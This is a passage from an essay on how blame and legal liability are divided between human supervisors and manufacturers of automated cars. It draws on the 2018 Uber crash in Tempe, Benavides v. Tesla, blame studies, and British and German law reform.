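The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity to respond to the danger at the time. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. A person can therefore be answerable even if she did nothing wrong. She may respond with a justification, which denies that she was at fault, or with an excuse, which admits a fault but explains why blame would be unfair.

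The watcher can offer a justification, since she was looking at the road and steered as soon as she understood that the car would not brake, while the daydreamer can offer at most an excuse. The maker also has to answer, and it had much more opportunity than either driver to take precautions. Baum and colleagues deny that responsibility is like a pie, in which a larger slice for one person leaves less for the others, so the maker still has to answer even if the drivers do. It would have to explain why it expected three seconds to be enough, and say how many drivers in its own tests had steered in time.

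## Who gets blamed: the Tempe crash and studies of public judgement

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had spent most of the six seconds before the crash looking down. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to a crime, while prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The case is a good test of the argument about responsibility because investigators documented both what Vasquez did and how Uber had arranged her job.

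### The last six seconds

The fullest account of the Tempe crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The investigators had the car's data and a video of the operator's face. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
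| 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It changes to "bicycle", which the system expects to stay out of the car's lane |
| 1.5 | It changes to "other"; the system plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | It changes back to "bicycle", now in the car's path; the system recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes |
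| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph |

Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's movement history whenever it reclassified the object, so it could not detect that Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Uber did expect its human operators to cope with jaywalkers, and trained them on a closed course with motorised dummies.

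When the system detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During that second the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car did not alert her that the delay had begun. If gentler braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

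That second mattered a great deal. The car was then travelling at 19.3 metres a second, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police found that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so its shortest stopping distance was

19.3² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

In theory, the brakes could still have stopped the car just short of Herzberg, though they take a moment to build up force, so the car might have hit her at low speed. Uber's software could not have braked that hard, because it limited braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly the force could rise. The design left the emergency to the operator, but an operator who first saw Herzberg at that moment would have had about a tenth of a second to hit the pedal, which is too little time to react.

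The Volvo also came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. With automatic braking, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But a British research centre re-created the crash on a track and also found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

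### The operator and her employer

While the car was moving on public roads that night, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. According to a streaming service's records, her account was playing a television show throughout the drive.

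She told investigators that she had been using the tablet operators used to report problems with the car, but its data show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), her lawyers later said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

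Uber prohibited operators from using phones at the wheel and could dismiss them for it, but it had also made phone use easier by removing a second employee from the car. Until the autumn of 2017, this employee sat beside the driver and recorded how the car behaved. Uber then had the driver do this on the tablet, which allowed the company to run more cars. The second employee could have spotted a hazard, and the NTSB thought their presence also reminded drivers of their duties.

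Uber had installed cameras facing the drivers, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a breach. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed a recording of Vasquez. She would have been looking down in about three of ten frames chosen at random from her last drive. The division had more than a thousand employees but no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management.

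Uber's test cars had driven this 11-mile route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times. The cars still reportedly needed a human to intervene about every 13 miles, or nearly once a lap. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert had told Vasquez that the system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Failures without an alert may have been much rarer. If so, she would have learned from experience that the car alerted her when she needed to take over, though she had been trained to watch the road regardless.

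### Would an attentive operator have stopped in time?

The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was 74 metres ahead and had just entered the next lane. Nothing blocked the view, and there were streetlights. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see her and start to respond, and would "likely" have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

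The lower estimate looks too cautious. It seems to come from subtracting the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the 3.9 seconds available. But the car needs only about 21 metres to stop, so the operator could have used the other 53 metres, or about 2.7 seconds at 44 mph, to react.

Supervising drivers in Merat and Jamson's simulator took an average of 2.4 seconds to respond, which would have been just quick enough here. But on Volvo's test track, 28 per cent of the drivers hit the obstacle, nearly all of them while watching the road. An attentive operator would probably have avoided Herzberg, but this is far from certain.

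Much of the disagreement is about how dark it was. In the forward-facing camera's video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators visited the road at the same time of night and could see considerably farther than the video suggests. A police officer driving the same car spotted a colleague in dark clothes, standing with a bicycle, from 194 metres away. That test was too easy, since the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. Sheila Polk, a county attorney who reviewed the case, also thought the video probably gave a false picture, and she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could or should have seen (Polk, 2019).

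Marc Green, a human-factors consultant, claims much more than the evidence supports in *Death By Uber 4*. He concludes that very few supervisors would have avoided the collision even if they had been watching, and that Vasquez's looking away "had no effect on the outcome". But in the previous part of the series, he accepts that the odds of avoiding it would "doubtless have been higher" if she had been looking at the road. She might still have hit Herzberg, but if her odds would have been better, Green can't say that looking away made no difference.

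### One guilty plea

The county where the crash happened had worked with Uber before, so its prosecutors passed the case to Polk's office in another county. In a short letter in March 2019, Polk wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but she did not explain why. She returned the case, and in September 2020 the original prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

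In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The court could reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, as the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports.

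At the sentencing hearing, NHPR reports, the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer answered that once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, it was "not a question of if but when" a crash would happen.

Both of them had a point. Vasquez was much more like the driver in the previous section who was reading his messages than the one whose mind had wandered. Starting a television show is a deliberate act, and she was a trained employee who knew the rule. An operator who was watching would probably have had time to stop. She deserves blame for the risk and a good deal of blame for the death.

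But Uber's managers also made choices that contributed to the crash, and they had months to think about them. They knew that operators used their phones, because they had caught some doing it. They still removed the second employee, who would have seen the phone, and rarely checked the cameras, which could have shown them what was happening. Anyone who blames Vasquez by tracing the crash back to an earlier free choice will also find several free choices made by Uber.

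The NTSB describes the Tempe operator's behaviour both as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction" and as "a typical effect of automation complacency". These can both be true, because each operator decides whether to pick up a phone, but the number who do so depends on how dull the job is, who else is in the car and whether anyone checks. If 20 operators in 250 use their phones under one arrangement and two in 250 do under another, everyone who used a phone is responsible for doing so, and the employer is responsible for choosing the first arrangement.

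### Do the NTSB's findings fit its probable cause?

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the "probable cause" of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing the road outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of the tests.

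Green finds this "astonishing" because the same report states that people are very poor at monitoring automation, that they do worse as it becomes more reliable, and that Uber had failed to guard against that weakness. He asks why, if Vasquez behaved as people normally do in that job, she is the cause and the company that designed the job only contributed.

Green's answer is that safety investigators traditionally reserve "probable cause" for whatever came last before the accident, and the person at the controls nearly always comes last. He cites a 2009 review of 27 accidents investigated by the NTSB, which named a human cause in 26 of them. But he adds that the NTSB did not apply even this rule consistently. Herzberg's last steps and the software's failure to recognise her were as close in time to the crash as Vasquez's last glance, yet the statement of causes does not mention the software's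 failure. Green would instead ask who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the crash. By that test, he puts Uber and Herzberg well ahead of Vasquez.

He also objects to "automation complacency" as an explanation. He argues that we infer she was complacent because she did not watch, and then say she did not watch because she was complacent. The label adds only the suggestion that her state of mind was at fault. By contrast, an investigator can observe the 73 laps and the missing colleague, and an employer can change both.

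The objection is partly right. The NTSB's facts do not contradict each other, since behaviour can be predictable and still cause a death. If a company leaves a cash box open in front of 250 people, a theft is predictable, but the thief still caused it. However, the NTSB gives no reason for counting the operator's inattention as the cause and Uber's failure to guard against it only as a contribution, when the crash would probably not have happened if either had been absent.

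Green overstates his case in other ways. He attributes to the NTSB an exclamation about Vasquez's complacency that came from a personal statement by its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg. Landsberg also called Uber complacent for removing the second employee because the tests were going well. Green is surely right that nobody could watch the same road with focused attention for 73 laps, but Vasquez could have avoided streaming a television show without doing that. He also argues that she was entitled to expect a timely alert, as in any Level 3 car. But whatever level Uber was aiming for, it had hired her to watch an unfinished system constantly and to intervene in emergencies.

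The NTSB says that it does not assign fault or blame, and American law bars using its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Few headline readers will know that, and Green is probably right that most people who read that an operator's inattention was the "probable cause" will conclude that she was to blame.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls a person a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a complex system's failure despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the technology and its reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator. She adds that it can happen by accident as well as by design.

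Elish opens with the Tempe crash but develops the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The plant shut itself down and started its backup pumps, as designed. Then a relief valve opened to release pressure and jammed open, letting cooling water drain away. Other valves, which should have let in more water, had been left shut by mistake after a test two days before.

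The operators faced a mass of alarms and misread them. They thought there was too much water in the system, so they switched off the remaining backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission later criticised the control room and the attitudes of management, but still wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish does not deny that the operators made it worse, but she points out that the control room gave them no direct reading of the water level, and that the tank they relied on instead stayed full throughout. The operators therefore acted on false information, which resulted from other people's decisions. The pipe had been giving trouble for weeks, but managers had not wanted to shut down the reactor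 to repair it, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

Vasquez's case fits this pattern less well. The operators at Three Mile Island were attending to their instruments and trying to save the reactor. Vasquez could have taken control at any time by touching the brake or the wheel, and nothing in the car gave her false information about the road. Uber's self-driving program also suffered, since Arizona's governor suspended its tests eight days after the crash and the company closed its Tempe operation that May.

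In the criminal courts, though, one employee, Vasquez, was convicted and the company was not. That does not prove that she received too much blame. Elish's concept of a moral crumple zone covers only blame that people wrongly place on an operator, so we have to decide how much blame Vasquez deserved before we can apply it to her. The concept is more useful as a warning to look beyond the person at the controls before making that decision. Vasquez seems to have deserved some blame and also to have drawn attention away from others who deserved it.

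### Five versions of a crash

Experiments can test whether people make allowance for a supervisor's limits. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, recruited 250 licensed drivers online and gave each of them one of five short stories. In every story, a partly automated car drives well for a long time, reaches a situation it cannot handle and signals the driver to take over at once. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes.

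The stories differed only in the driver's behaviour beforehand. In one, the driver stayed fully attentive. In two, the driver was distracted for a few seconds, either by looking for a podcast or by a stray thought about dinner. In the other two, the distraction was meant to last longer, with the driver reading news articles or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated how aware the driver was and how able the driver was to take control. They then rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer on separate scales from 0 to 100.

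Participants understood that distraction makes a driver less aware of the road and therefore less able to take over. But when they thought a driver was less able to prevent the crash, they did not assign the driver less responsibility or the manufacturer more. They assigned the driver by far the most responsibility in every version. In the researchers' statistical model, the driver received about 56 points more than the manufacturer and 65 more than the car.

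Participants also held the daydreamers about as responsible as the drivers who had chosen to do something else. They held the attentive driver somewhat less responsible than the distracted ones, but still much more responsible than the manufacturer.

Many participants explained that the driver had chosen to use the car, knew that it might fail and had accepted the duty to supervise it. Some referred to the manual. They evidently came up with the opponent's argument from the previous section themselves. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react held the driver less responsible.

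Beckers and colleagues call the result a "culpability gap" because they think responsibility should fall as ability falls. Their results are weaker evidence of unfair *blame* than their title suggests. They asked how "responsible" each party was, and deliberately left the word broad enough to cover legal, causal and moral responsibility and the duties of a role. Someone could give the daydreaming driver 85 points because supervising was the driver's job, and still think the driver deserved little condemnation.

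The comparison between daydreaming and deliberate distraction is also imprecise. The 99 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from about 2 points in one direction to 10 in the other, so people may make a modest distinction that this experiment was too small to detect. The long daydream, as printed in the paper, lasts only "a few seconds", like the short one. If participants read that wording, it may explain why the daydream's length made little difference. Of the 250 participants, 201 had rarely or never driven a partly automated car, so they may not have known how hard it is to keep watching one.

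Still, the main result agrees with earlier work that Beckers and colleagues cite. Awad and others had found that when a human and an automated car both make a mistake, people blame the human more. Other studies found that blame moves to the car or its maker when the person inside has no means of overriding the automation. People seem to take control into account, but crudely, giving much more weight to whether the person had a steering wheel than to whether they could have used it in time.

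Later research supports part of this but does not settle it. The literature review in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) describes a study in which people held humans less responsible as the level of automation rose, partly because they thought the humans had less control. They still held humans partly responsible at high levels of automation. Another study, of social media comments, found that people blamed the automated system and the way companies had publicised it as well as the driver. Neither study repeats the comparison between a daydreaming driver and a deliberately distracted one. Beckers and colleagues did not tell their participants about research on what long supervision does to attention, and they leave open whether learning about it would make people judge the daydreamer more kindly.

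### Does blame keep people careful?

Someone could accept everything said about Uber and still defend blaming the operator, because she was the last person who could have prevented the death. If operators could use the tedium of the job as an excuse, more of them would watch television while working, and more pedestrians would die. On this view, we blame the person nearest to the accident, whether or not she deserves all the blame, because doing so keeps other operators careful.

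This argument is reasonable when applied to phone use, because an operator who fears losing her job can choose to leave her phone in her bag. It is a poor argument when applied to mind-wandering, which people usually notice only after it has happened. A motorist supervising her own car is also already risking her life, so the threat of blame probably gives her little extra reason to pay attention.

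Even for phone use, the threat of punishment has to be believable to deter operators. Under Uber's rules, an operator who used a phone would lose her job. Yet the NTSB reports that between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the rule, dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest. We don't know how many others it missed, because it rarely looked. Suppose an operator uses her phone on 20 shifts. If managers review one shift in a thousand, chosen at random, they have a 2 per cent chance of catching her. If they review one in 20, the chance is 64 per cent. More frequent checks would deter her far better than a harsher penalty she never expects to face.

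Prosecution after a death is an especially weak deterrent for the same reason. Vasquez's fleet had driven the route tens of thousands of times without killing anyone, so an operator who looked at her phone had good reason to expect to get away with it again.

Blame encourages care only when careful people receive noticeably less of it, so the pattern that Beckers and colleagues found would also be a poor deterrent. A driver gains little by putting the news away if people hold her about as responsible for a stray thought as for reading it, and only a little more by paying attention if they would still hold her mainly responsible.

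Blaming the operator can also take pressure off the company, which has more ways to prevent the next crash. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept the cars to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, put a second employee back in each car, and limited each person to four hours at the wheel per shift. A new camera system alerted the driver and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber had also removed the one-second delay and found a way to keep Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

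Prosecutors did not charge Vasquez until almost two years later, so her prosecution cannot have caused these changes. The changes followed a death, a public scandal and the loss of permission to test in Arizona, which all put pressure on Uber. Anyone who defends blame because it makes people careful should therefore want a good share of it to fall on the company.

Green argues that treating human error as a crime makes the public less safe, though he offers no figures. One possible reason is that people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. Uber encouraged operators to report their own breaches of its rules, but an operator who admitted to using her phone could expect to lose her job. Random checks of the recordings would not have depended on confessions, and would have given managers a chance to stop the phone use before anyone was hurt.

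## How the law divides responsibility between supervisor and maker

When a supervisor misses a machine's error, the law can assign responsibility in three ways. It can leave the whole duty with the supervisor, as ordinary negligence rules usually do for partly automated cars. It can find both the supervisor and the maker at fault and divide the damages between them. Or it can remove the duty to watch, as Britain and Germany have done to different degrees, though only for cars that do not need constant supervision.

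### Reasonable care

Under negligence law, a driver is liable if she took less care than a reasonable driver would have and someone was harmed as a result. In principle, this is close to the fairer version of the fourth premise, which judges a supervisor by her care instead of the outcome.

However, the standard takes little account of a particular person's ability. In the English case of Nettleship v Weston (1971), a learner on her third lesson failed to straighten the wheel after a turn and hit a lamp post, breaking the kneecap of the friend who was teaching her. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent driver, which she could not yet meet. It also halved her friend's damages because he had shared control of the car, so courts were dividing fault between driver and supervisor long before cars could drive themselves.

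Inability can excuse a driver who had no reason to suspect it. In Mansfield v Weetabix (1998), a lorry driver crashed into a shop because an illness he did not know about had lowered his blood sugar and impaired his brain. The court found no negligence. A motorist whose mind wanders in a Level 2 car has a weaker excuse, since everybody knows that minds wander. But few motorists know how much more their minds wander when the car has driven for a long time without a mistake.

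It is harder to decide whom a court should compare the supervisor with. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records the usual understanding of Level 2, which both sides in that case accepted. The driver must keep her eyes on the road and brake, accelerate and steer as if the system were off, which amounts to driving the car herself. Yet more than a quarter of the drivers on Volvo's test track hit the obstacle, nearly all of them while looking at the road. A court that compares a supervisor with an alert manual driver may therefore call her careless for performing as supervisors normally do. Under ordinary negligence law, comparing her with other careful supervisors would hold her to a standard that people can meet.

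### Eleven seconds in Key Largo

The best-known attempt to divide fault is Benavides v. Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, switched on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 mph. Sixty-six seconds before the crash, the display had shown him a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

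The driver dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. It pushed the Tahoe into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee accepted that, had he been looking, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres). At 62 mph, the car took 11 seconds to cover that distance. It would have needed 48 metres to stop under hard braking (8 m/s²), so he could have waited about nine seconds before braking, whereas the driver in the earlier motorway example had 1.2 seconds.

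Autopilot shut itself off, with a visual alert, only 1.65 seconds before impact. The car was then about 46 metres from the Tahoe, too close to stop even if McGee had braked at that instant. But he hardly needed an alert, because the law required him to keep his eyes on the road as he approached a junction, and he could have done that.

### Why the case against Tesla reached a jury

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had told the emergency operator that he wasn't looking, and he later testified that he knew it was his job to react to stop signs. One of the plaintiffs' experts agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the collision in the last five seconds.

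Tesla recorded McGee's misuse of Autopilot while he owned the car, but neither gave him more training nor significantly restricted his use of the system. Its cars gave an audible warning when the driver seemed inattentive. If the driver ignored the warnings, the car recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot. As Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains, the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee often did so. He had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, about one every four days, including one on the drive that ended in the crash.

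Tesla's manual also limited Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, to highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road with a stop sign at the end. After an earlier fatal Tesla crash, the NTSB had recommended that makers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattention. It wrote to six carmakers, including Tesla, which did not reply. NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot gave drivers a lot of confidence but did too little to keep them attentive.

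In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a jury could find Tesla partly responsible. She held that an injury may have several legal causes, and that the driver, McGee, was not the only one just because he admitted failing in his duty. Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn about the danger of driving without looking because that danger is obvious. Bloom thought the question was instead whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee knew the car would not stop for signs, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to avoid a parked car. Bloom wrote that a juror could conclude that he saw himself as a captain with a capable first mate.

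The plaintiffs had less evidence that a different design would have prevented the crash. Their experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. Mary Cummings, one of these experts, had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confuses people. A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. That share is small, but it would amount to 7,000 of 100,000 customers. Cummings's best argument, about the strikeouts, was that suspending drivers from Autopilot for repeated inattention, a rule Tesla introduced in a later recall, would probably have kept McGee from using it that day.

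### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

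The split helps injured bystanders more than it helps supervisors. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that if McGee had been hurt and had sued Tesla, he would have received nothing in most American states, because those states bar claims by anyone who bears most of the fault. It adds that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. European product law protects bystanders more. Under a new EU directive covering products sold from 9 December 2026, a maker cannot reduce what it owes for a defective product by pointing to a third party's share of the fault. It can still point to the injured person's own fault, so an injured supervisor might again receive less or nothing.

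Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Tesla has argued throughout that McGee deserves all the blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The plaintiffs' lawyer, Adam Boumel, says that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla put it on the road before it was safe.

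In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argue against liability. The plaintiffs had said the car lacked three features: software limits on where Autopilot would run, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The groups reply that these features were not customary in 2019 and that Florida law judges a product by what was known and feasible when it was made. They add that braking for objects beside the road would produce false alarms and might cause rear-end collisions. They also warn that makers who fear huge verdicts will leave out new safety technology.

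The point about braking is fair, and Uber's engineers also worried about false alarms. The argument from custom is weaker for the other two features. General Motors was already using a camera to watch the driver around 2017, and the NTSB had recommended both kinds of safeguard before McGee bought his car, so a jury did not need hindsight to think of them. The features at issue would have made the supervisor's job easier, and it would be odd to protect innovation in safety technology by excusing makers who leave it out.

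Much of the appeal is about punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law firm, argues that Florida reserves them for conduct close to manslaughter, and that they are unavailable when a maker met industry standards, tried to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than somebody else. The first two points count in Tesla's favour if the evidence supports them. The third would produce a bad rule for supervised machines. A supervisor is always the last person who could have acted, so juries will often assign her the larger share of the blame. A maker could then escape punitive damages because of her failures, even if it knew they would happen.

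Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asks the court to overturn the verdict or at least to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The Foundation thinks the US Constitution allows no more than an equal amount. These are the main possibilities:

| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
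|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Cap of three to one | $42.6m | $127.8m | $170.4m |
| Cap of one to one | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.2m |
| No punitive damages | $42.6m | None | $42.6m |
| Tesla not liable | None | None | Nothing |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. Florida's legislature may change the rules whatever the court decides. A bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

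The verdict fits the argument about responsibility well but supports only part of it. McGee resembles the driver who was reading his messages, not the one who watched the road and acted too late. The jury could reasonably put most of the fault on him and still hold Tesla responsible for making a foreseeable kind of misuse so easy. It did not have to decide who should answer when an attentive supervisor doesn't have enough time to act.

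### Suits that ended before trial

Juries might have considered that question in other cases, but Tesla settled several of them. Days before the Benavides trial began in July 2025, it settled a suit over the death of Jeremy Banner, whose Model 3 drove into a tractor-trailer with Autopilot on (Sri, *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit*). A Florida appeals court had earlier refused to allow punitive damages in that case, and the Washington Legal Foundation relies heavily on that ruling. In September 2026, Tesla settled with the family of a Californian driver whose Model S ran into a parked fire truck at 70 mph (Electrek, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

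The third case is the most relevant to the premise about time. In 2023, Johna Story, aged 71, got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around a crash caused by sun glare. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving, which also requires the driver to supervise, struck and killed her. Her daughter sued both Tesla and the driver. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes NHTSA's wider investigation, which found crashes in which the system failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or warned the driver too late to react. The parties settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court has ruled on how many seconds the driver had or what a careful supervisor would have done in that time.

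In October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian Tesla owners sue as a group over allegations that the company misled them about self-driving, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

### Lifting the duty in Britain

Britain's Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, drew on research on attention in their joint report of January 2022. They observed that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to take an active part in it. They therefore recommended that a vehicle should count as self-driving only if it is safe without a person watching the road or the vehicle. A car that needs this monitoring would count as assisting its driver, even if its maker calls it self-driving.

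Parliament adopted this line in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if no individual is controlling it or monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". The government can authorise a vehicle that does this safely and legally. The person in the driving seat then becomes a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence because of how the car drives. If the car runs a red light while she is reading, the authorities have to take the matter up with the company behind the system. They can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it hides safety information from them.

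The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and must take over when the car issues a "transition demand". The car has to give her enough time to prepare, keep driving meanwhile, and deal safely with the situation if she fails to respond. Her immunity for the way the car drives ends when that time runs out. People can meet this duty because it starts with a signal and allows for someone who misses it.

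Few people can benefit from the immunity yet, since it applies only to authorised vehicles. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Until the authorisation scheme is running, the Act does not protect a motorist who reads at the wheel.

Even then, the Act will not reduce the liability of Level 2 drivers. The Law Commissions concluded that passive monitoring is hard and removed it from the legal duties of people in self-driving cars, but a person whose car still needs monitoring remains liable as an ordinary driver. The Act may help Level 2 drivers most clearly by restricting marketing. It makes it an offence to promote a car in a way likely to confuse people into thinking it can drive itself when the government has not authorised it to do so. The restrictions are meant to prevent mistakes like McGee's belief in his copilot.

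### Looking away but staying ready in Germany

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let a driver turn her attention away from the road while a highly or fully automated system drives. She is still legally the driver and must stay alert enough to take over. She must take over without delay when the system signals her to, or when she notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

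The first duty is reasonable if the car gives enough notice, such as the roughly ten seconds normally available under UN Regulation 157. The second is harder to judge. If other drivers are sounding their horns, or the car has started to brake for no reason, even somebody reading a newspaper should look up. But someone the law allows to read may miss an obstacle that would be obvious to a person watching the road. Courts would have to interpret "obvious" from the position of someone who is reading, or they would bring back the duty to monitor that the law had lifted.

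German law also separates compensation from blame more than American law does. The keeper of a car, usually its owner, has to compensate people it injures even if nobody was at fault, so an injured pedestrian can be paid without proving that the driver was inattentive. Compulsory insurance covers this liability, and the 2017 reform doubled its limit to €10 million for deaths and injuries caused while such a system is in use. The driver is also liable unless she can show that she was not at fault. This resembles the shared-cost arrangement that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin preferred.

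### A ten-second rule for the cases in between

The British and German reforms leave a gap where a car does most of the driving but the law still expects a person to intervene. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, call this "the awkward middle" in a 2023 article of that name. They propose that the law treat the automation as a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and hold the manufacturer responsible for its negligence. A victim could then compare the car's behaviour with that of a careful human driver, without needing costly expert evidence to prove that the software was defective.

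Widen and Koopman would let responsibility return to the person in the car only after she had a fair chance to take over. She would have at least ten seconds after a takeover request, and longer if the situation needs it, before she could be at fault for what the car does. A maker would not escape responsibility if its system switched itself off just before impact, as Autopilot did 1.65 seconds before McGee's crash.

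Ten seconds is a sensible minimum because it falls in the middle of the range of time budgets that researchers recommend, according to Liang and colleagues. A fixed period also gives makers a clear target and means courts don't have to assess each driver's reactions. Some drivers would still need more time, so the allowance for longer periods matters.

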